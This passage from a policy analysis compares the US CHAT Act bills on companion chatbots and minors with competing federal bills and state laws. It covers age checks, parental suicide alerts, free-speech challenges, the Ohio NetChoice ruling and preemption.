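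The signers cited several security failures. Outabox, which provided facial recognition to in-person businesses, lost more than a million consumer records in 2024. AU10TIX, which verifies identities for Uber, TikTok and LinkedIn, also had a security incident. TeaOnHer, an app on which men share dating stories, left photos of users' driver's licenses and matching selfies publicly accessible, and TechCrunch's journalists found them in about ten minutes.

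These cases show that both specialists and small developers fail to protect such data. The letter's broader statistics are less useful. For example, it cites an Experian estimate that one in four children will suffer identity theft or fraud before turning 18, but the figure does not show how much of that crime would come from age checks.

Companion chatbots add a risk of their own because users confide in them. Sparzynski and Frei describe a leak that exposed intimate conversations and content from 400,000 users of two companion apps. No identity documents leaked, but if the companies had kept such documents in the same system, a thief could have matched a user's sexual or suicidal messages to a name and a face.

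Husted's reply is that the bill limits age information to what is "strictly necessary." The coalition's letter did not mention this limit, but the Consumer Choice Center did, and answered that even the necessary data would be extremely sensitive. The limit also has a gap, because the 2025 bill lets companies keep compliance records and requires a company that wants the safe harbor to demonstrate that it followed accepted verification standards. That would give the company's lawyers a reason to keep more evidence. Congress could have reduced the danger by requiring companies to delete each document after the check and keep only the result.

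Even a data deletion rule might not reassure the public. Fortune (2026) reports that many age verification laws already include one, but that incidents involving two verification vendors for the chat platform Discord have eroded confidence in such rules. In the survey Fortune describes, 79 percent of respondents worried about privacy and data security in age checks, and 66 percent cited the risk of identity theft.

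The CHAT Act 2.0 removes most of this problem by requiring only a stated age and date of birth. A database of birthdays is much less valuable to a thief than one of passports. However, a child can get past the question by entering a false birth year. Some companies might still check documents voluntarily to protect themselves against users who lie about their age.

Users can get around even strict age checks. After the United Kingdom's age verification rules took effect in 2025, Proton VPN reported a 1,400 percent surge in new registrations for its service, which can make a user appear to be in another country. The coalition cited this as proof that people distrust age checks. It is also evidence that people avoid them, although the figure does not show how many of the new users were children.

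ITIF, one of the signers, has proposed a third approach: a "child flag" that parents can switch on once in a phone's or computer's settings (Ambrose, 2026, *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*). Apps and websites with age-restricted content would have to check for the flag and block the child, without collecting documents. This would be harder for a child to evade than a birthday question, at least on a device the parents control.

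In the Texas case, Apple's controls failed J.F.'s parents because Character.AI was rated 12+. A flag would have failed too unless the law had treated Character.AI as age-restricted. Sen. Andy Kim separately introduced the Digital Age Assurance Act in July 2026, which his office says would create new age reporting requirements. Passing it alongside the CHAT Act 2.0 might make up for that bill's weak age check.

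### When a parent gets the alert

Both versions of the bill would require companies to alert a parent when a child writes about suicide or self-harm. Megan Garcia and J.F.'s mother would have wanted such an alert, and a parent who gets one can remove pills or a gun from the house. The coalition did not challenge the alerts in its letter, but the alerts could harm some teenagers in two ways.

One concern is that a teenager who knows about the alert may stop writing about suicide, or move to a service that sends none. Evidence from medicine supports this concern. In a randomized trial that Carol Ford and colleagues published in *JAMA* in 1997, 562 high school students listened to a recording of a doctor's visit. When the doctor promised confidentiality, 67 percent said they would seek care in future, compared with 53 percent when the doctor did not mention it. The figure was 72 percent when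 the promise was unconditional and 62 percent when it had exceptions. The trial measured stated intentions about a doctor, and teenagers may feel differently about a chatbot. Doctors also break confidentiality when a patient's life is in danger, accepting that this may deter some teenagers from seeking care.

In FOSI's *Connected and Protected* (2025), a survey of 1,000 children aged 10 to 17 and their parents, nearly nine in ten children said they were comfortable telling their parents when something online felt unsafe. But Common Sense Media's finding that only a third had told a trusted adult about inappropriate chatbot content suggests that fewer do so in practice. Automatic alerts are most useful for children who wouldn't have told their parents, though some of these children have good reasons not to.

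The alerts could also endanger children whose parents cause their distress. If a girl writes that she wants to die because her father beats her, the alert might go to her father. A school counselor could call child protective services instead. Neither version of the bill makes an exception for such cases. An exception would be hard to apply, since software would have to detect abuse from a few messages, and a false report could keep a loving parent uninformed. Still, Congress could have let trained staff decide whether to send the alert.

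The CHAT Act 2.0 makes small changes here. It replaces "immediately" with "without unreasonable delay" in tiers II and III, which might give a company time to have a person read the conversation first and catch false alarms, such as a line of dialogue in a story. Because nobody has to verify the parent's contact details, a child could name an aunt or a teacher instead. This would protect a few children by accident, but others would use it to hide from parents who could help. Both versions treat a 17-year-old the same as a nine-year-old, although the older child has a much stronger claim to privacy.

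### Is a chatbot's reply protected speech?

The First Amendment limits how Congress can regulate speech, so a challenge to either bill would depend partly on whether a chatbot's replies count as speech. Sparzynski and Frei note that many people think they do, but that this is controversial. Some argue that a reply no person composed doesn't express anyone's ideas. Others argue that developers shape the replies through their design choices, and that users have a right to receive information whatever its source.

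In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Judge Conway wrote in May 2025 that she was not prepared at that stage to hold that Character.AI's output was speech, but she did not decide that it could never be speech. She also allowed the company to rely on the First Amendment rights of its users. The families and the companies settled before an appeals court could take up the question.

A month after Conway's ruling, the Supreme Court voted six to three in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* to uphold a Texas law that requires age verification on websites where more than a third of the content is sexual material harmful to minors. The majority applied intermediate scrutiny, which requires a law to serve an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. It reasoned that minors have no right to see such material and that the burden on adults is incidental.

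*Paxton* helps Husted defend the rule that blocks minors from sexually explicit chatbots. It helps less with the rest of the 2025 bill, which would require an age check before a conversation about homework or the death of a pet. Because minors have a right to most speech of that kind, a court might apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that a law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. The CHAT Act 2.0 is easier to defend on this point because typing a birthday burdens adults less than uploading a license. It also preserves more of the anonymity that the Consumer Choice Center wants to protect, since users would give their age but not their name.

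The "not human" notices raise a separate issue because the First Amendment also restricts laws that force people to speak. Courts are usually more lenient when a business has to disclose a plain fact about its product, and this fact is hard to dispute. Sparzynski and Frei report that a California Assembly committee viewed that state's similar notice favorably. The CHAT Act 2.0 requires the notices only for minors, which makes them even easier to justify.

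But the rewrite also creates a new problem, because the duty to keep chatbots from "encouraging or normalizing" physical violence covers conversations with adults. An adult who writes a war novel or plays out a horror story with a chatbot may want violence to seem normal within the fiction. Congress could limit the duty to minors, as the text already does for sexual content.

### Ohio's social media law in court

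The best test of parental consent is an Ohio law that Husted championed as lieutenant governor. The Social Media Parental Notification Act requires social media and gaming companies to get verifiable consent from a parent before a child under 16 opens an account. Ohio passed it in the 2023 state budget, and it was due to take effect on 15 January 2024.

NetChoice sued ten days before that date. Judge Algenon Marbley blocked the law within days and struck it down permanently in April 2025. A divided Sixth Circuit reversed that decision in *NetChoice, LLC v. Yost* on 18 June 2026.

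The two sides disagree about who decides for the child. According to WYSU's *Panel of federal judges upholds Ohio's age verification law on social media* (2026), Paul Taske of NetChoice argued that Ohio had made the decision first and left parents to override it. In the Ohio Attorney General's *Statement From AG Wilson on Ruling in Social Media Parental-Consent Case* (2026), Andy Wilson replied that parents, "not social media companies," should have a say in what children see. Taske is partly right when parents have no preference, because the child is kept off social media unless they act. But the consent rule gives parents who do care a power that is hard to exercise alone, as J.F.'s family found.

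According to internetcases, the court accepted that the law regulates content and must survive strict scrutiny, and concluded that it does survive. That makes the ruling a more useful precedent for the 2025 bill than a win under an easier test would have been. Reason's critical report, *6th Circuit backs ban on Ohio minors using social media* (2026), includes both the court's description of the law as only a "marginal burden" and the objection that everyone would have to verify their age.

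The court also held that NetChoice could not assert the rights of minors, because its members' commercial interest in keeping minors online conflicts with the minors' welfare. A chatbot company would face the same objection in the Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee. Conway had been more lenient with Character Technologies in Florida. Teenagers or their parents could avoid the problem by suing in their own names.

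The precedent is fragile, however. Judge Clay wrote the lead opinion, Judge Batchelder agreed only with the result, and Judge Ritz dissented. Clay Calvert, a First Amendment scholar, calls the decision an unusual setback for NetChoice and argues that it should be reversed (Calvert (2026), in *Flawed Appellate Decision Upholding an Online Parental-Consent Mandate Merits Reversal*). The case is also less relevant to the CHAT Act 2.0, which requires a parent's contact details but not parental consent to open an account.

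Despite its victory, Ohio has not yet been able to enforce its law. The Sixth Circuit refused to reconsider the case in early August 2026 (MediaPost's *Court Refuses To Reconsider Ohio Parental Consent Law* (2026)), but on 17 August it ruled that the state could not enforce the law yet (MediaPost's *Court Preserves Block On Ohio Social Media Law, For Now* (2026)). In late October, NetChoice was preparing to ask the Supreme Court to hear the case, and a filing previewed its arguments (MediaPost's *NetChoice To SCOTUS* (2026)).

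### Reactions to the CHAT Act 2.0

Few outside groups seem to have commented publicly on the rewrite. The nearest thing to a response from the 2025 critics is Ambrose's report for ITIF, which came out on 10 August 2026, less than two weeks after Husted and Kim introduced the bill. It gives general advice on chatbot laws, and the CHAT Act 2.0 follows about half of it:

| Ambrose's advice | CHAT Act 2.0 |
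|---|---|
| Write clear definitions with carveouts | Excludes several kinds of narrow-task chatbot |
| Encourage parental controls | Requires them on minors' accounts |
| Address children's conversations about suicide | Requires notice to parents, with crisis referral in tiers II and III |
| Set standards for licensed AI professional services | Requires licensed supervision of minors in tier III |
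| Fund more research | Orders a federal study but provides no money |
| Do not require age checks for all users | Asks every new user for an age and date of birth |
| Do not rely on warning labels | Requires repeated "not human" notices for minors |
| Do not ban targeted advertising | Bans it when it draws on minors' conversations, emotions or behavior |
| Do not regulate time limits | Requires break reminders and lets parents limit use |

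Ambrose objects to age checks partly because they make chatbot companies collect more personal information. Typing a birthday is much less intrusive than the document scans that ITIF opposed in 2025, so Husted and his critics are now closer on that issue. They are further apart on advertising because the rewrite adds an advertising ban that the 2025 bill didn't have.

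## How does the CHAT Act compare with other chatbot rules, and how far did it get?

Neither version of the CHAT Act appears to have had a hearing or a vote. Congress instead advanced other members' chatbot bills in 2026, and several states had already turned some of the same ideas into law.

### Two bills in one committee

Husted introduced the 2025 bill on 4 September 2025, and the U.S. Senate referred it to its Commerce Committee the same day. The legislative tracker PolicyRisk lists one cosponsor, Bernie Moreno, Ohio's other Republican senator, who signed on two months later. The CHAT Act 2.0 went to the same committee and, as of late August 2026, also had one cosponsor, Kim. The GUARD Act, a stricter bill from Missouri Republican Josh Hawley, had 19 cosponsors from both parties by May 2026.

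The rewritten bill, the CHAT Act 2.0, also came late. Husted and Kim introduced it eight days before the Commerce Committee voted on chatbot bills on 5 August, and the committee did not take it up. Kim got two amendments into a competing bill, the CHATBOT Act, but the committee's announcement lists them only by number, so it is unclear whether they include anything from the CHAT Act 2.0.

A bill expires if it is not enacted by the end of the two-year Congress in which it was introduced. A senator can introduce the same text in the next Congress, but it gets a new number and starts again in committee. Husted will have left the Senate by then. Kim and Moreno both have terms that run until January 2031, so either senator could reintroduce the version he cosponsored. Neither appears to have announced a plan to do so.

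### The competing Senate bills

Four other Senate bills overlap with much of the CHAT Act. Hawley wrote the GUARD Act with Richard Blumenthal, Democrat of Connecticut. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, wrote the CHATBOT Act with Brian Schatz, Democrat of Hawaii. The SAFE KIDS Act comes from John Curtis, Republican of Utah, and Adam Schiff, Democrat of California. Ed Markey, Democrat of Massachusetts, sponsors the Youth AI Privacy Act.

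| Bill | Chatbots covered | Parent's role | Main limits for minors | Progress by August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 bill (S. 2714) | Companion | Consent; alerts about suicidal messages | No access to sexually explicit chatbots | In Commerce Committee |
| CHAT Act 2.0 (S. 5154) | Companion and educational | Contact details; controls; alerts | No memory in tier II; supervised use in tier III | In Commerce Committee |
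| GUARD Act (S. 3062), original text | All for age checks; companions for the ban | None | No AI companions | Judiciary Committee approved a replacement text |
| CHATBOT Act (S. 4407) | AI chatbots in general | Family accounts for children; consent for teens; alerts | Most protective settings by default | Commerce Committee approved it |
| SAFE KIDS Act (S. 4855) | AI chatbots in general | Alerts if a minor asks about suicide | No advertising or obscene material | Parts merged into the CHATBOT and Youth AI Privacy Acts |
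| Youth AI Privacy Act (S. 4199) | AI chatbots in general | Can extend the memory limit | No advertising; 30-day memory by default | Commerce Committee approved it |

Only Husted's bills depend on a chatbot's primary purpose. The U.S. Senate's *SAFE KIDS Act* (2026) instructs courts to read "AI chatbot" broadly. It excludes systems that cannot respond outside a narrow purpose, and those that businesses, schools and other organizations deploy without intending minors to use them. It would therefore cover ChatGPT regardless of its primary purpose. This addresses the gap Adam Raine's case exposed, but the same rules would also apply when a child only wants help with fractions.

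The original text of the GUARD Act, the U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025* (2026), would require age checks for every AI chatbot but ban minors only from AI companions. It defines these as chatbots "designed to encourage or facilitate" simulated friendship, emotional interaction or therapy. A general-purpose chatbot could meet that definition more easily than the one in Husted's bill, because a product can facilitate companionship without existing mainly to provide it.

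### Age checks and parents

The GUARD Act's original rules on accounts follow Husted's 2025 bill almost word for word, including the freeze on existing accounts. Husted's bill came almost eight weeks earlier.

Hawley's text was more explicit in stating that a typed date of birth was not enough and in barring companies from sharing or selling age data. So Husted's approach to age checks got its widest backing in Hawley's bill while Husted was abandoning it in his own. However, the Judiciary Committee replaced the whole text of Hawley's bill before reporting it, so the final version may handle age differently.

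The CHATBOT Act avoids checking every user's age. As introduced, the bill would make a company require a family account if it "knows" that a user is a child (U.S. Congress). Adults would keep their anonymity, but a nine-year-old who claimed to be 30 might avoid the requirement, and the company would have little reason to check closely. The committee later amended the bill.

The bills also differ in how much they let parents decide. Under the CHATBOT Act, a parent would oversee a child's use through the family account and would have to consent before a teen could use a chatbot. According to Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, parents could also limit the time spent and switch off push notifications and reward features. These controls are similar to what J.F.'s parents lacked, and they would apply to chatbots of every kind. The GUARD Act's ban would take the choice away from parents,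 so a mother could not let her isolated son practice conversations with a companion even if she wanted to.

All but two of the bills in the table provide for alerts to parents about suicide. Cruz said the CHATBOT Act's alert applies when a young user is connected to a family account. The SAFE KIDS Act would require notice "as soon as feasibly possible," a standard similar to the CHAT Act 2.0's "without unreasonable delay."

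### How long a chatbot may remember

The CHAT Act 2.0 would ban tier II companions from remembering earlier conversations with minors. Markey's bill is less strict. As introduced, it would have required the FTC to limit how long a chatbot could use a minor's personal data to shape its replies. *Senate Commerce Advances Kids' Online Safety Bills* (Casper, 2026) reports that the committee replaced this with a default limit of 30 days, which parents can extend with verifiable consent.

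Cruz argued that parents should be able to choose a longer period, because memory makes a chatbot more useful for tasks such as learning a language. Markey defended the cap as a guardrail against "effectively having a permanent memory for minors." Both have a point, and the compromise suits a tutor better than a companion. If the 30 days run from each conversation, a child who chats every day will always be talking to a chatbot that remembers the past month, which is long enough to keep up a simulated romance. Husted and Kim's ban would do more to prevent that kind of attachment, but it would also stop a companion from remembering that a child had been bullied the day before.

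### Penalties

The original GUARD Act was the harshest of these bills. It would make it a federal crime, with fines of up to $100,000 per offense, to offer a chatbot while knowing or recklessly disregarding that it encourages suicide or violence. It would create similar crimes for chatbots that risk drawing minors into sexually explicit conduct. The CHAT Act relies only on civil enforcement. Markey's bill originally let individuals sue, but the committee removed that right, according to EPIC's *Senate Commerce Committee Advances Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026).

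### The House vote

The House worked on a larger package, the KIDS Act (H.R. 7757), which covers both chatbots and social media. Its chatbot section developed from the SAFE BOTs Act, a House bill that would require chatbots to tell minors they are AI, offer crisis hotline details and suggest a break after three hours.

In March 2026 the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the package 28 to 24. Every Democrat voted against it, as Axios reported in *House GOP advances kids' online safety package*, and preemption was one of their main objections. Forty-four attorneys general also opposed the preemption, because if a federal law replaces stronger state rules with weaker ones, states can no longer enforce the protections they have already passed.

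The committee's Republican chairman, Brett Guthrie, and its senior Democrat, Frank Pallone, then negotiated a text they could both support. The House passed it on 29 June by 267 to 117, according to *Kids' safety package wins House approval* (Office of Representative Lieu, 2026). The fast-track procedure required two thirds of those voting, or 256 votes.

The bigger obstacle was the Senate. A week before the vote, Blumenthal had called the package's revised House version of the Kids Online Safety Act "dead in the Senate" (MediaPost's *House Lawmakers Revise Kids Safety Bill* (2026)). The two chambers disagreed about whether social media companies should have a duty of care, a legal duty to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm to minors (Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026)). The chatbot rules were therefore part of a package that senators rejected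 for reasons that had little to do with chatbots.

### The Senate committee votes

Senators advanced their own bills separately. The Judiciary Committee approved the GUARD Act unanimously on 30 April. *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (Office of Senator Hawley, 2026) describes the approved bill as still banning AI companions for minors and imposing criminal penalties.

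On 5 August the Commerce Committee approved four child-safety measures by voice vote, which the Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation* lists:

- the Kids Online Safety Act, which covers social media, games and messaging apps;
- the Youth AI Privacy Act;
- the CHATBOT Act;
- the Children's Artificial Intelligence Toy Safety Act, which orders a study of AI toys and a plan from two federal agencies.

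A fifth bill, on age checks for pornography websites, won 15 votes to 13, but too few senators attended in person for the result to count.

The SAFE KIDS Act was not on the list, but other bills adopted much of it. The Office of Senator John Curtis says the CHATBOT Act adopted its rules on AI disclosures, obscene material, help with suicide and notice to parents. The SAFE KIDS Act's advertising ban, data limits and whistleblower protections went into Markey's bill. Husted and Kim could have aimed for the same result, since the CHATBOT Act now contains parental controls, alerts and "not human" notices much like theirs.

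The CHATBOT Act also had far more support from organizations than Husted's bills. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Schatz's CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor* lists 18 supporting groups, from the American Federation of Teachers to the conservative America First Policy Institute.

Liu (2026) reported in *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online* that Cruz planned to seek Senate floor votes while negotiating with the House. On 28 August, several child-safety bills were still waiting for floor votes or further committee action, according to the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH, 2026), which campaigns for stricter rules on technology companies. None of the chatbot bills appears to have become law by 5 December.

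Another route was the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. In June, two senior members of the Judiciary Committee, Republican Chuck Grassley and Democrat Dick Durbin, filed child-safety measures as amendments to it (Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* (2026)). Senate leaders would still have had to select them for a vote.

### Objections to the competing bills

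The Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon, opposed both chatbot bills before the August vote. Casper reports that the association argued parents should remain in charge, using tools they already have, and that "prescriptive federal mandates" would replace their judgment. This objection applies more to the GUARD Act's ban than to the CHATBOT Act, which mostly gives parents more control. The Texas case also shows that existing tools can fail.

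The libertarian Reason Foundation's *The Senate's CHATBOT Act could undermine privacy and free speech* objects more specifically that companies would have to collect more sensitive data and build their services around family accounts, with default settings fixed by law. Linking a child to a parent requires information about both, but the amount depends on how much proof the company must obtain. A rule based on what the company knows should require less information than Husted's 2025 bill.

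Digital rights groups are divided. The Electronic Frontier Foundation's India McKinney called the chatbot bills and two others "censorious and privacy invasive" (McKinney (2026), in *Tomorrow's U.S. Senate Vote*). EPIC, a privacy organization, endorsed Markey's bill in March and still welcomed it after the committee weakened it, because it limits manipulative design, advertising and the use of minors' data to train AI. They disagree partly because Markey's bill mainly restricts what companies may do with data they already hold.

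Another criticism, from the Leadership Conference's Center for Civil Rights and Technology and seven partner groups, is that privacy protections should not stop at 18.

### What states already require

States moved faster than Congress. New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025. It requires companies to tell users, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours afterward, that they are not talking to a human. Companies must also have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

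California's SB 243 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers chatbots capable of meeting a user's social needs and sustaining a relationship across multiple interactions. Because this definition depends on what a chatbot can do rather than its main purpose, general-purpose chatbots are less likely to fall outside it. Companies must publish a protocol on suicide. If they know a user is a minor, they must also remind the user every three hours that the chatbot is not human and to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images. Someone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

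California's SB 243 probably influenced the CHAT Act 2.0. Both use the phrase "across multiple interactions," and both exclude customer service bots, simple voice assistants and game characters that cannot discuss mental health or sex. Lawler's House draft, which has similar exclusions, dates from a week after the governor signed SB 243.

Two more states regulate chatbots used for mental health. Illinois bars companies from offering AI therapy unless a licensed professional conducts it, and Utah limits how companies can use and sell what people tell mental health chatbots.

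| CHAT Act idea | Closest rule in these four states' chatbot laws |
|---|---|
| "Not human" notices | New York for all users; California for known minors, and for others who might be misled |
| Break reminders | California, for known minors |
| Referral to crisis services | California and New York |
| Licensed professional for AI therapy | Illinois, for all ages |
| Limits on advertising based on conversations | Utah, for mental health chatbots |
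| Age verification for every user | None |
| Parent's consent for an account | None |
| Alerts to parents about suicidal messages | None |
| Ban on memory of past conversations | None |

These states mostly adopted the measures that require companies to know the least about who the user is. A company can show everyone a notice or a hotline number, but to alert a parent, it must first know that the user is a child and who the parent is. Measures that depend on this information are also the ones that most distinguish Husted's bills.

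Other states may have gone further since then. By one count, legislators in 37 states put forward about 126 chatbot bills in 2026. In Ohio, House Bill 524 proposed penalties for AI models that encourage people to harm themselves or others.

McQue reported for NPR that Google was drafting chatbot legislation around the country. Google had been a defendant in the Character.AI lawsuits, so it has an interest in rules that it already meets and that keep families from suing. The bills it helped write are not necessarily weak, but legislators should check such drafts for omissions, starting with the right to sue.

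### Would the CHAT Act override state laws?

The 2025 bill does not mention state chatbot laws. Courts would therefore apply the ordinary constitutional rule that federal law overrides a state law if a company cannot obey both or if the state law obstructs Congress's goals. Most state chatbot rules would survive that test. A company that showed a "not human" notice every 60 minutes under Husted's bill would also satisfy New York's three-hour rule, and Californians would keep their right to sue.

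The CHAT Act 2.0 is less clear because it mentions some state laws and not others. It preserves state laws on "the privacy or security of personal information," except where they are "inconsistent" with the act (U.S. Senate). If a state banned all sales of minors' data while the federal act allowed them with a parent's consent, a company could obey both by selling nothing, so a court should probably let the state ban stand. But the act does not say that stricter state rules are consistent with it, and a company that wanted to sell the data would argue that they are not.

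The clause also leaves out safety laws such as California's SB 243, which is mainly about suicide, sexual content and deception, not personal information. A company might argue that Congress protected privacy laws and deliberately left the others open to preemption. Courts are usually reluctant to infer preemption that Congress hasn't stated, especially in areas such as health and safety that states have long regulated, so California would have the better case. Adding a sentence that allows states to give minors more protection would avoid the dispute.

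Preserving state law is a political disadvantage for the CHAT Act 2.0. In December 2025 President Trump called for a federal law to override state AI rules, although he exempted child safety protections. Technology companies that operate nationwide generally want a single standard. Husted's office describes the bill as a "federal framework," but companies would have to follow it in addition to every state's rules, so they have little reason to support it.
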